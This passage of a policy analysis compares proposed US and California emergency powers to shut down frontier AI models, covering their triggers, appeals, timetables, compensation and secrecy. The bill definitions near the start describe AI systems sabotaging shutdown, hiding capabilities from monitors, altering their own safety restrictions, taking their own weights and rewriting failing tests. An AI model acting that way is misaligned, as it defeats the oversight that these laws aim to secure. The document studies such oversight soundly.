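The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. Before ordering a company to act, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

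The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
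- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitor, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The list is not exhaustive and the definition sets no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it could cover a coding agent that rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the program. The Secretary's response must be proportionate to the incident, so a court would probably overturn a shutdown over a rewritten test. But the definition would still let the Secretary consider an order over almost any serious misbehaviour.

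The trigger is otherwise narrow. The Secretary could act only after an incident had happened, not on a test showing that a model would help someone build a weapon. The bill would probably not have allowed the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, which followed researchers' report of a jailbreak.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense for a simulated attack in a sealed laboratory, since developers would stop looking for dangerous behaviour if finding it could trigger an order. It is less clear whether the exclusion still applies when a model under test escapes and attacks a real company. The definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once the model escapes. The developer could reply that the test was still running. Legislators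 could easily settle this in the bill's text, and should do so.

### What happens after a kill-switch order

The company must preserve the model's weights and its operating data, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary then verifies this. A company that ignores an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, and the Secretary has five days to answer. US aviation law sets the same deadlines for a pilot's challenge to an emergency grounding, but a judge at a separate agency hears that challenge. If the Secretary does nothing for five days, the company's request fails automatically, so the company could lose without anyone having read its evidence.

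The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the ruling and no special test for the court to apply. It also doesn't require the Secretary to give the company written reasons, so the judges might have little to review at first.

An order has no expiry date. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident, the determination behind the order and the action required, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It does not require the Secretary to publish anything.

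### The FRONTIER Act's two-stage order

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much more detailed bill on the same day. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and cover training and internal use as well as public release.

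A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving weapons assistance that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Secretary can therefore act on a prediction, while the AI Kill Switch Act requires that an incident has already occurred.

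The definition would have been open to dispute in June, when Anthropic said that rival models could find the same software vulnerabilities as its own. The bill excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so a rival chatbot would not count under that exclusion. Anthropic could still have argued that help from any public chatbot is "publicly available" under the weapons clause, and the text does not clearly settle the point.

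The Secretary would act in two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger is too imminent. In that case, the Secretary must explain this in writing. A final order requires a written finding with the facts and main reasons. If the department has published relevant test methods, it must apply them and include the results.

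Here is the slowest timetable the bill allows for an order issued without notice:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order would otherwise have lapsed |
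| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer that requests its hearing on the first day can shorten this by about a week, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. Each renewal lasts at most 90 days and requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. That would make it harder to repeat a move like the Interior Department's second drilling moratorium.

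Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions. The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. This would have been a large improvement for Anthropic, which had no published conditions to meet in June.

An order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would normally not bind someone unconnected to the developer who downloaded an open-weight model before the order.

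### Up to 45 days without a court

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. This protects the developer better than the aviation procedure, in which the judge reviewing an emergency assumes that the government's facts are true. But the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the bill does not provide an independent reviewer.

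The developer can get independent review only after a final order, which it can challenge in the federal district court in Washington. Until then, no court may suspend or review the provisional order, except on claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution.

A company might not fit that exception if it claimed that the Secretary had used a valid power in order to punish its speech. Anthropic won its California case against the Pentagon partly on such a claim, and Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's actions 27 days after they began. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could argue that a judge in a similar case had to wait. The argument might well fail, but the company would lose time fighting it.

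Congress could reasonably want to keep judges from restarting a dangerous model after an hour's argument, the way the Utah court delayed DigiCert's certificate revocations. But a ban of up to 45 days is a blunt way to do that. The Supreme Court upheld immediate mine closures partly because operators could get a decision on temporary relief within five days and then go to court.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, lets a company reach the D.C. Circuit quickly but gives the judges less written material to review. Combining its quick access to a court with the FRONTIER Act's written reasons would be better than either proposal alone.

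### The SAFE AI Act and the bills' prospects

On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a third federal proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with due process for developers. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the bill's text. How well the power protects anyone will depend on that text, since nearly every emergency law promises due process but the protections provided vary greatly.

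The sponsors call their proposal a floor, meaning that states could adopt stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside verification or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 among the laws the act targets.

An emergency shutdown power is not on that list, so California might be able to adopt one even if the FRONTIER Act passed. But the state could no longer require incident reports or independent tests, so officials deciding when to use the power would have to get much of their information from the federal government, the press or whatever the developer chose to share.

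| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California report | Recommendations; the emergency power still needs legislation |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced and sent to House committees on July 23 |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline only; no bill introduced |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Unless the current Congress passes both bills before it ends in early January, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to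 *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). All three federal proposals have sponsors from both parties, so they could survive the change. In California, Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor may have other priorities.

### How the proposals compare

The SAFE AI Act has no bill text to compare yet. The other three differ most in when the government may act and how long an order lasts.

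| | California report | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent threat the company cannot or will not address | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Not named | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting an under secretary |
| Standard of proof | A credible reason | None stated; the Secretary "determines" that an incident occurred | A preliminary determination, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" at the hearing |
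| Effect during review | Order stays in force | A request to reconsider does not suspend it | Order stays in force unless the Secretary or, after a final order, a court suspends it |
| Expiry | None in the governor's summary | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Public record | None in the governor's summary | None required | Final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions |
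| Compensation | None in the governor's summary | None | None |

Neither bill would compensate a developer for a mistaken order. A company that lost its main product for 45 days and then won its hearing would get the product back but bear the losses from the shutdown. It could sue under the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes, but courts seldom award money for orders meant to protect public safety.

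Congress could limit compensation to shutdown orders that had no reasonable basis when the Secretary signed them. Without any compensation, a careless order costs the department that issued it very little, but paying for every mistake could make officials too slow to act.

### The case for an express power

Supporters point out that developers currently decide for themselves when to stop. Jacobs argues that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. In the governor's release, Newsom compares leaving AI regulation to the companies with letting a fox guard a henhouse. A developer that has spent billions on a model has a strong reason to interpret an alarming result generously, though OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that companies sometimes stop voluntarily.

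Lieu makes a more legal argument. In a news report posted by his office, he says the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The June order supports his point about process, since the government stopped two models without a new law but never published its reasons.

The FRONTIER Act would allow federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the procedure it sets out. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. An official could try to avoid this rule by giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology from foreign rivals. The bill partly addresses this by covering actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, but a court would still have to determine the official's real motive.

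### Objections from industry and civil liberties

Industry's objections go back to SB 1047. Jackson reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Hugging Face all criticised that bill, and that opponents called some of its requirements technically infeasible. This objection is hard to maintain for hosted models now that Anthropic has switched off two of them within a day of receiving an order. It is still correct for open-weight models, because no developer can switch off a downloaded copy. The AI Kill Switch Act mostly avoids this problem by covering companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service.

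TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the bill raises questions about how businesses that use AI systems would keep operating during a shutdown. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. The Secretary must also consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

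Those duties apply to the rules but not to the emergency order, which only has to be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary could therefore shut down a model that hospitals use without first considering what the hospitals would do. One more sentence in the emergency clause could require that step, which would take very little time if the rules had already required companies to map their critical customers.

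Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that officials may not know what evidence justifies a shutdown, or whether the shutdown procedure works. California's "credible reason" trigger is the most open to this criticism. Supporters can answer that nobody can list every way a new technology may fail, and that a rigid trigger could leave the state unable to act in a disaster it had not foreseen. That is a good reason to make the trigger broad, but not to leave it untested. The FRONTIER Act answers the criticism better by requiring the Secretary to apply published test methods, although this requirement applies only where such methods exist and does not have to be met before a provisional order.

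The civil-liberties objection is that a power to shut down a chatbot is also a power over speech. Millions of people use these systems to read, write and ask questions, so shutting one down can interrupt far more lawful expression than closing a factory would. An administration could also use the power against a company it disliked. That concern is not just theoretical, because a federal court found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.

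A supporter can reply that the danger would remain without a new law, because officials have already used older powers against the same company. Specific triggers, written reasons and an expiry date make a pretext harder to defend. I find this persuasive for the FRONTIER Act's final orders.

The reply is weaker for provisional orders, which can be based on a preliminary view and last 45 days, and for the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires no written reasons and sets no end date.

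### Would any of them create a public log?

Neither bill requires a transparency log, and the governor's summary of the California report does not mention one. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it requires the Secretary to publish every final order, renewal and rescission, and to describe and justify any redaction. Provisional orders and refusals to lift an order stay unpublished.

The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended as a provisional order. The public would have received the document lifting them but not the order itself. If the Secretary had let the order lapse, the bill would not have required publishing anything.

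The AI Kill Switch Act would make it hard to keep an order secret, because the company would have to notify its users. They would learn that the order exists and how it affects them, but not necessarily why the Secretary issued it. Under the bill, nonpublic information that the company submits is exempt from freedom-of-information laws. The exemption does not cover the Secretary's order, so a journalist could request it, though the department might find other grounds to refuse.

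Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could publish its orders on an ordinary web page and later change or remove them, as happened to the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of each order, including provisional ones, within three days, and a report on all orders at least twice a year. If the department later altered its version, the committees could compare it with their copies. But the bill does not require them to publish those copies, so everyone else would depend on a committee to check for changes and disclose them.

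## Combining immediate shutdown with later review

Nobody yet runs a shutdown procedure that combines a fast order with written reasons, a record outsiders can check and a prompt ruling by someone independent. Each part already exists somewhere, so a legislature could combine them.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Speed | Reasons | Record | Reviewer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June export-control order | Models off within hours | None published | None public | The department that issued it | Full access after 19 days |
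| Pentagon designation | Agencies acted the same day | Memo finished three days later | Court docket | Two courts | One designation blocked after 27 days |
| Certificate revocation | 24 hours or five days | Usually a standard code | Lists that drop expired certificates | None | A new certificate |
| Logs for AI agents | Minutes | A code or free text, if any | Transparency log | None yet | None on appeal |
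| EU content moderation | At once | Statement to the user | Public database with gaps | The platform, then an outside body | Restored post, if the platform agrees |
| Account bans by AI companies | At once | No firm promise of detail | Totals at best | The company | Restored account |
| FAA emergency order | At once | Given to the certificate holder | Case file | A judge at another agency | Suspension of the order |
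| Italy's ChatGPT order | At once | Published in full | The regulator's website | The regulator | Return after 29 days |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | At once | Written | Final orders only | The Secretary, then a court | Lifting once conditions are met |

Speed is the easiest part of this combination to achieve. *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. Willison (2026) recorded that a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute received its last answer just before 9:59 pm, about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

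An agency can also give reasons without delaying a shutdown. Italy's privacy regulator set out the accusations in the same order that stopped ChatGPT. In June, by contrast, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Independent review is harder to find. Aviation has the best model, in which a judge outside the agency rules within five days, but the judge must assume that the agency's facts are true. Certificate Transparency has the best record but no reviewer.

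### What an hour of shutdown costs

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a regulator might shut down an AI system immediately and still need a quick review. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous. If it is dangerous, it does $50 million of harm an hour. If it is safe, stopping it costs the developer and its customers $2 million an hour.

- Expected harm averted by a shutdown: 10% × $50 million = $5 million an hour
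- Expected cost of a mistaken shutdown: 90% × $2 million = $1.8 million an hour

The regulator should therefore act at once. Holding a five-day hearing first would allow $600 million of expected harm to avoid $216 million of expected cost.

However, the cost of a possible mistake keeps growing, reaching about $778 million over 18 days, the length of the June controls. If a reviewer could identify a safe system after five days, the expected saving would be $562 million.

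If a regulator follows this reasoning, nine out of ten of its shutdown orders will stop a safe system. Each order would still be right given what the regulator knew when signing it. A reviewer should therefore ask separately whether the order was reasonable when it was issued and whether it should continue.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

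| Assumption | Value in the example | Acting first does more harm than good if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is dangerous | 10% | Below 3.8% |
| Hourly harm if it is | $50 million | Below $18 million |
| Hourly cost of stopping a safe system | $2 million | Above $5.6 million |
| Share of the harm that a shutdown prevents | 100% | Below 36% |

The last row is relevant to Anthropic's argument in June that rival models could find the same software vulnerabilities. If attackers can switch to another model, a shutdown causes the same disruption but prevents much less harm. The same applies if many people have already downloaded the model.

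Quick review is worthwhile only if the reviewer is accurate enough. Releasing a dangerous system does more harm than keeping a safe one off, so the reviewer must be at least 2.8 times as likely to release a safe system as a dangerous one. A reviewer who decided by coin toss would make things worse.

A milder measure can have a greater net benefit than a full shutdown. If blocking one feature prevented 80% of the harm at a tenth of the cost, its net benefit would be $3.82 million an hour, compared with $3.2 million for switching everything off.

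The example also assumes that losses stay constant, but customers may wait a few days and then leave for good. If the cost of stopping a safe system rose to $10 million an hour in the second week, the regulator would need a 17% chance of danger to justify continuing the shutdown, up from 3.8%.

Officials could abuse this kind of arithmetic by imagining a large enough disaster. At $5 billion of harm an hour, a 0.04% chance of danger would justify a shutdown, and nobody can measure a probability that small. The regulator should therefore have to cite specific evidence, such as a test result, as well as an estimate of the harm.

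### A timetable

The following procedure combines the aviation deadlines with a log, an expiry date and a reviewer who can examine the facts.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Before signing | The developer gets an hour to respond, unless a warning could help someone cause harm |
| Hour 0 | The regulator logs the order and a commitment to its short reasons; the host stops the system |
| Hour 6 | The developer receives fuller reasons and the conditions for resuming; the reviewer receives all the evidence |
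| Day 2 | Deadline for objections |
| Day 5 | The reviewer rules on whether there is an emergency and whether a milder measure would be enough |
| Day 14 | The order lapses unless the regulator renews it on new evidence |
| Day 30 | Deadline for a decision after a full hearing; a first renewal lasts no longer than this |
| Day 90 | The regulator publishes the sealed reasons, except for parts the reviewer agrees to keep secret |

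Talking with the developer for an hour before signing the order is worthwhile even in an emergency. In the invented example, the delay allows $5 million of expected harm. A five-day shutdown costs $240 million if the system is safe, or $216 million when weighted by the 90% chance that it is. The conversation is therefore worth the delay if it has more than about a 2.3% chance of showing that a safe system is safe, assuming it never leads the regulator to drop a sound order. It might also reveal that the developer cannot carry out a narrow order, which was Anthropic's problem in June.

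"New evidence" should include a fresh test that shows the old fault in the current version, but not a resubmission of the first test. If the regulator had to find a new danger every fortnight, a developer could leave the fault unfixed and wait for the order to lapse.

Under this timetable, Anthropic would have had Commerce's reasons by 11:21 pm on June 12 and a ruling by June 17, 13 days before the controls ended. If Commerce had won that ruling, it would have had to renew the order by June 26, which would have required testing Anthropic's new safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eventually cited an "evaluation of the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Outsiders cannot tell from that phrase what had changed since June 12.

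The timetable uses calendar days because a hosted model earns money and can do harm at weekends too. If the reviewer misses the day-5 deadline, a duty judge should take the case within 24 hours, so that the model isn't restarted, or the order upheld, just because of a clerical delay.

### Who may appeal, and who decides

The reviewer should examine every emergency order, whether or not anyone appeals. The remaining question is whom the reviewer must hear.

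The developer should be able to contest every part of a shutdown order. A customer that depends on the system, such as a hospital, usually cannot tell whether the model is dangerous, but it knows what will happen when the model stops. It should be able to ask for a narrower order or more time, but only for itself. In the Alegeus lawsuit, a court order covering 72 certificates contributed to a delay in revoking more than 83,000, which shows why that limit is needed. There are too many individual users to hear separately, so one appointed lawyer could speak for all of them.

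The reviewer should not work for the department that issued the order. A board with its own engineers could decide faster than an ordinary court, and a court could hear appeals from the board. But if the President could dismiss its members at will, they might hesitate to rule against the administration, and a judge with technical advisers would be safer.

Review by an outside official can be useful even if the official has no power over the shutdown order. An executive order by the Governor of California (2026) requires the state's chief information security officer to review new federal designations of companies as supply-chain risks. If the officer finds a designation improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from the company. The federal designation remains in force, but the company can still sell to state agencies, and the public gets a second opinion on the designation.

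### What the regulator should have to prove

The regulator should bear the burden of proof, and that burden should increase as the regulator has more time to investigate. Specific and credible evidence of a danger in the next few days is enough for the first order. By day 5, the regulator should show that the danger is probably real enough to justify continuing the shutdown and that no milder measure would deal with it. At the full hearing, it should prove its main facts on the balance of probabilities (more likely true than not).

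To keep a system shut down, the regulator should have to prove facts about the risk, for instance that a jailbreak works on the current version and gives attackers help they cannot easily get elsewhere. The reviewer can then judge whether that risk is large enough to justify the shutdown. If the regulator had to prove that a catastrophe would probably happen, it would have to lift the shutdown of a system with a 40% chance of causing one.

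The regulator should have to explain in its first written reasons why no measure milder than a shutdown would work. Milder measures include blocking one technique, disabling one tool, returning customers to an earlier version and limiting access to known organisations. Commerce used the last of these when it partly restored Mythos 5. The regulator will sometimes be right that none would work, particularly if it doesn't yet understand the fault.

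### Compensation

In the invented example, a mistaken five-day shutdown costs $240 million. That could exceed a small agency's budget, so the regulator could hardly pay for every mistake. But if it paid no compensation, it would bear none of the cost of delay.

One compromise is to compensate the developer for the regulator's delay but not for a reasonable first order. Payments would start if the regulator missed a deadline or kept the system off after the regulator's own tests had cleared it. If the order had no reasonable basis when the official signed it, payments would run from the start of the shutdown.

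*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) makes a similar argument about people whom the police detain by mistake after a terrorist attack. Ackerman wants the detaining agency to compensate them from its own budget, so that it has a reason to identify wrongful detentions quickly. He concedes that Congress might refund the money but still expects the threat of losing it to have some effect. Canada's Emergencies Act already requires compensation for people whom emergency measures injure.

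### How far to trust the executive

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wrote his essay in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He accepts that a government must act forcefully after an attack, and his main fear is that temporary powers will become permanent. He would let the executive act alone for a week, or two if the legislature is not in session. After that the emergency would need votes:

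1. a simple majority, for two or three months
2. 60%, for another two months
3. 70%, for two more
4. 80%, for every extension after that

As the required majority rises, a smaller minority can end the emergency. The executive also has a reason to use its powers moderately from the start, because it will soon need its opponents' votes. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires a 60% majority for extensions after the first few months.

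Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, defend a much larger role for the executive in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). In a line that Ni Aolain quotes, they observe that in an emergency "the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer". They think judges are right to defer and should uphold emergency measures that have any rational basis. The government can move faster than a court and usually knows more about the threat.

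They also reject three common criticisms, summarised in a review published by the Brennan Center: that panic drives emergency measures, that elected leaders place the burdens on minorities, and that each emergency permanently increases executive power. If those criticisms are wrong, strict review slows the government down while protecting few people.

Ackerman replies that courts correct their mistakes too slowly. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime detention of Japanese Americans in *Korematsu v. United States*. Later judges and scholars condemned the decision, but Congress did not compensate the survivors until 1988. Such slow correction might be tolerable if emergencies came once in a generation, but Ackerman expects terrorist attacks to come more often.

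Posner and Vermeule can use the same case against Ackerman, since it shows that judges are no braver than politicians when a threat seems real. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, also argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. If frightened politicians pass repressive laws after each attack, they seem unlikely to adopt or obey a scheme that restrains them. Ackerman partly answers this by proposing that Congress pass the scheme as an ordinary statute between attacks, but a later Congress could repeal it in a panic.

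The two sides disagree less about the first week than about what follows. Ackerman doubts that judges should second-guess the declaration of an emergency at the start, because a country that has just been attacked cannot spare the time. There is therefore a good case for deferring to the regulator in the first hours of an AI shutdown, when it may have the only evidence and delay could be very harmful.

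The case for deferring to the government becomes much weaker within days of a shutdown. A security service may know things about a terrorist group that no judge can check, but a developer often knows more about its model than the government does, and the developer and the government can both run the same test for the reviewer. The Pentagon dropped its most alarming claim about Claude after Anthropic answered it. Reviewing an order against one product is also far less work than reviewing a national emergency, so a five-day ruling is realistic here even if Ackerman is right about terrorism.

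Ackerman's requirement of an actual attack fits AI less well. He distrusts a test of "clear and present danger" because security services always have frightening secret reports that outsiders can't check. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly requires an incident to have occurred. But a laboratory can demonstrate that a model helps people attack a power station before anyone tries it. A regulator should be able to act on such a prediction, without waiting for an attack, if the reviewer can repeat the test behind it.

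### Serial renewal

An expiry date does little if renewal is routine. Ackerman gives the example of Israel, which, when he wrote, had been in an official state of emergency since its creation. Its basic law limited an emergency to one year but let a simple majority renew it indefinitely. Ancient Rome avoided this by giving its emergency dictators six months with no renewal. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none broke the rule.

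A ban on renewal would be too rigid for AI, because some models may stay dangerous. Having a legislature vote every two months on a single company's product wouldn't make sense either, since its members could end up trading votes for campaign donations. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would better suit an emergency rule for the whole industry. For a single model, the reviewer could instead demand more from the regulator at each renewal. After the full hearing, the regulator would need the reviewer's permission for each further period of up to 90 days. From the second such period, the regulator would also have to show that the developer had failed to meet the published conditions or that nobody could make the model safe.

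The regulator could still evade the limit by letting one order lapse and issuing another under a different law. The rule should therefore cover any order against substantially the same system over the same facts, whichever agency issues it. A public log would help outsiders spot replacement orders.

### Pressure without an order

The procedure is weakest when officials make an informal request, such as by telephone. Officials reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withdraw or limit models voluntarily. If a company agrees to such a request, a reviewer has nothing to examine. Strict rules for formal orders may even encourage officials to make informal requests instead.

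The law could require officials to log any request to withdraw or restrict a model within a day of making it, and let the company log the request if they do not. It could also treat a request backed by a threat as an order, with the same deadlines. Neither rule helps if both sides want to keep the request secret, as they may when the company wants a government contract. Employees and customers might reveal some of these requests, and protection for whistleblowers would make that more likely.

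A shutdown may end with an agreement, as when Commerce dropped its controls after Anthropic made several security commitments. A company that is losing money every hour will agree to many terms, so the reviewer should see any such agreement and strike out those unrelated to the danger.

### Secret evidence

Some evidence will be classified, for example because it came from a spy. The reviewer can hear it in a closed session, but a session with only the government present would have the same fault as the one-sided hearing in Utah. A lawyer with a security clearance should therefore attend on the developer's behalf and challenge the evidence.

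A lawyer with a security clearance usually cannot discuss the secret evidence with the client. This is a serious handicap in an AI case, because the developer's engineers may be the only people who can explain why a test gave a misleading result. At least one of those engineers should therefore have a clearance too. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, so clearances must be arranged before a shutdown order arrives. Large developers could have cleared staff ready in advance, and the reviewer could keep a panel of cleared lawyers and engineers for small developers.

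The developer should also get an unclassified summary that is specific enough to answer. In many cases the secret will be how the government learned of a fault, and the fault itself can be shown to the company that has to repair it. If the regulator cannot provide such a summary, the reviewer should give the evidence less weight, though it may still justify a few days' shutdown. For emergency powers generally, Ackerman also suggests giving the minority party control of the legislative committees that oversee them. Members of such a committee would have a motive to question claims of secrecy.

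### Stalling

A developer gains little by prolonging an appeal while its model is off, but it might ask for more time and then argue that the shutdown order has expired. Any extension the developer requests should therefore postpone the order's expiry date by the same amount.

Delaying the review is more advantageous if another court will allow the model to restart in the meantime. To prevent a repeat of the Alegeus restraining order, only the designated reviewer or the court above it should be able to grant a stay, and only after hearing from the regulator. That hearing could take a few hours. Hundreds of customers could also overwhelm the reviewer with separate requests, so the reviewer should hear similar ones together.

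### A reviewer who always defers

The FAA won all of the first 130 or so reviews of its emergency findings. Reviewers of AI shutdowns could also come to defer to the regulator by habit, as Posner and Vermeule would predict. A long run of government victories would not prove such deference, because the regulator might be bringing only strong cases.

An outside panel could check the reviewer's work by repeating the tests behind a sample of old orders on the preserved models. It could also occasionally give the reviewer a practice case with a serious flaw hidden in the evidence, such as a test of the wrong model, to see whether the reviewer would still uphold the order.

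The expiry date gives some protection even if the reviewer never disagrees with the regulator. A judge who feels unqualified to assess a cyberattack can still see that 14 days have passed without a renewal. Ackerman similarly relies on courts to enforce the required majorities. But the protection is modest, because in the invented example a mistaken shutdown has an expected cost of about $605 million over 14 days, nearly three times the five-day cost, and the cost keeps rising if the reviewer approves every renewal.
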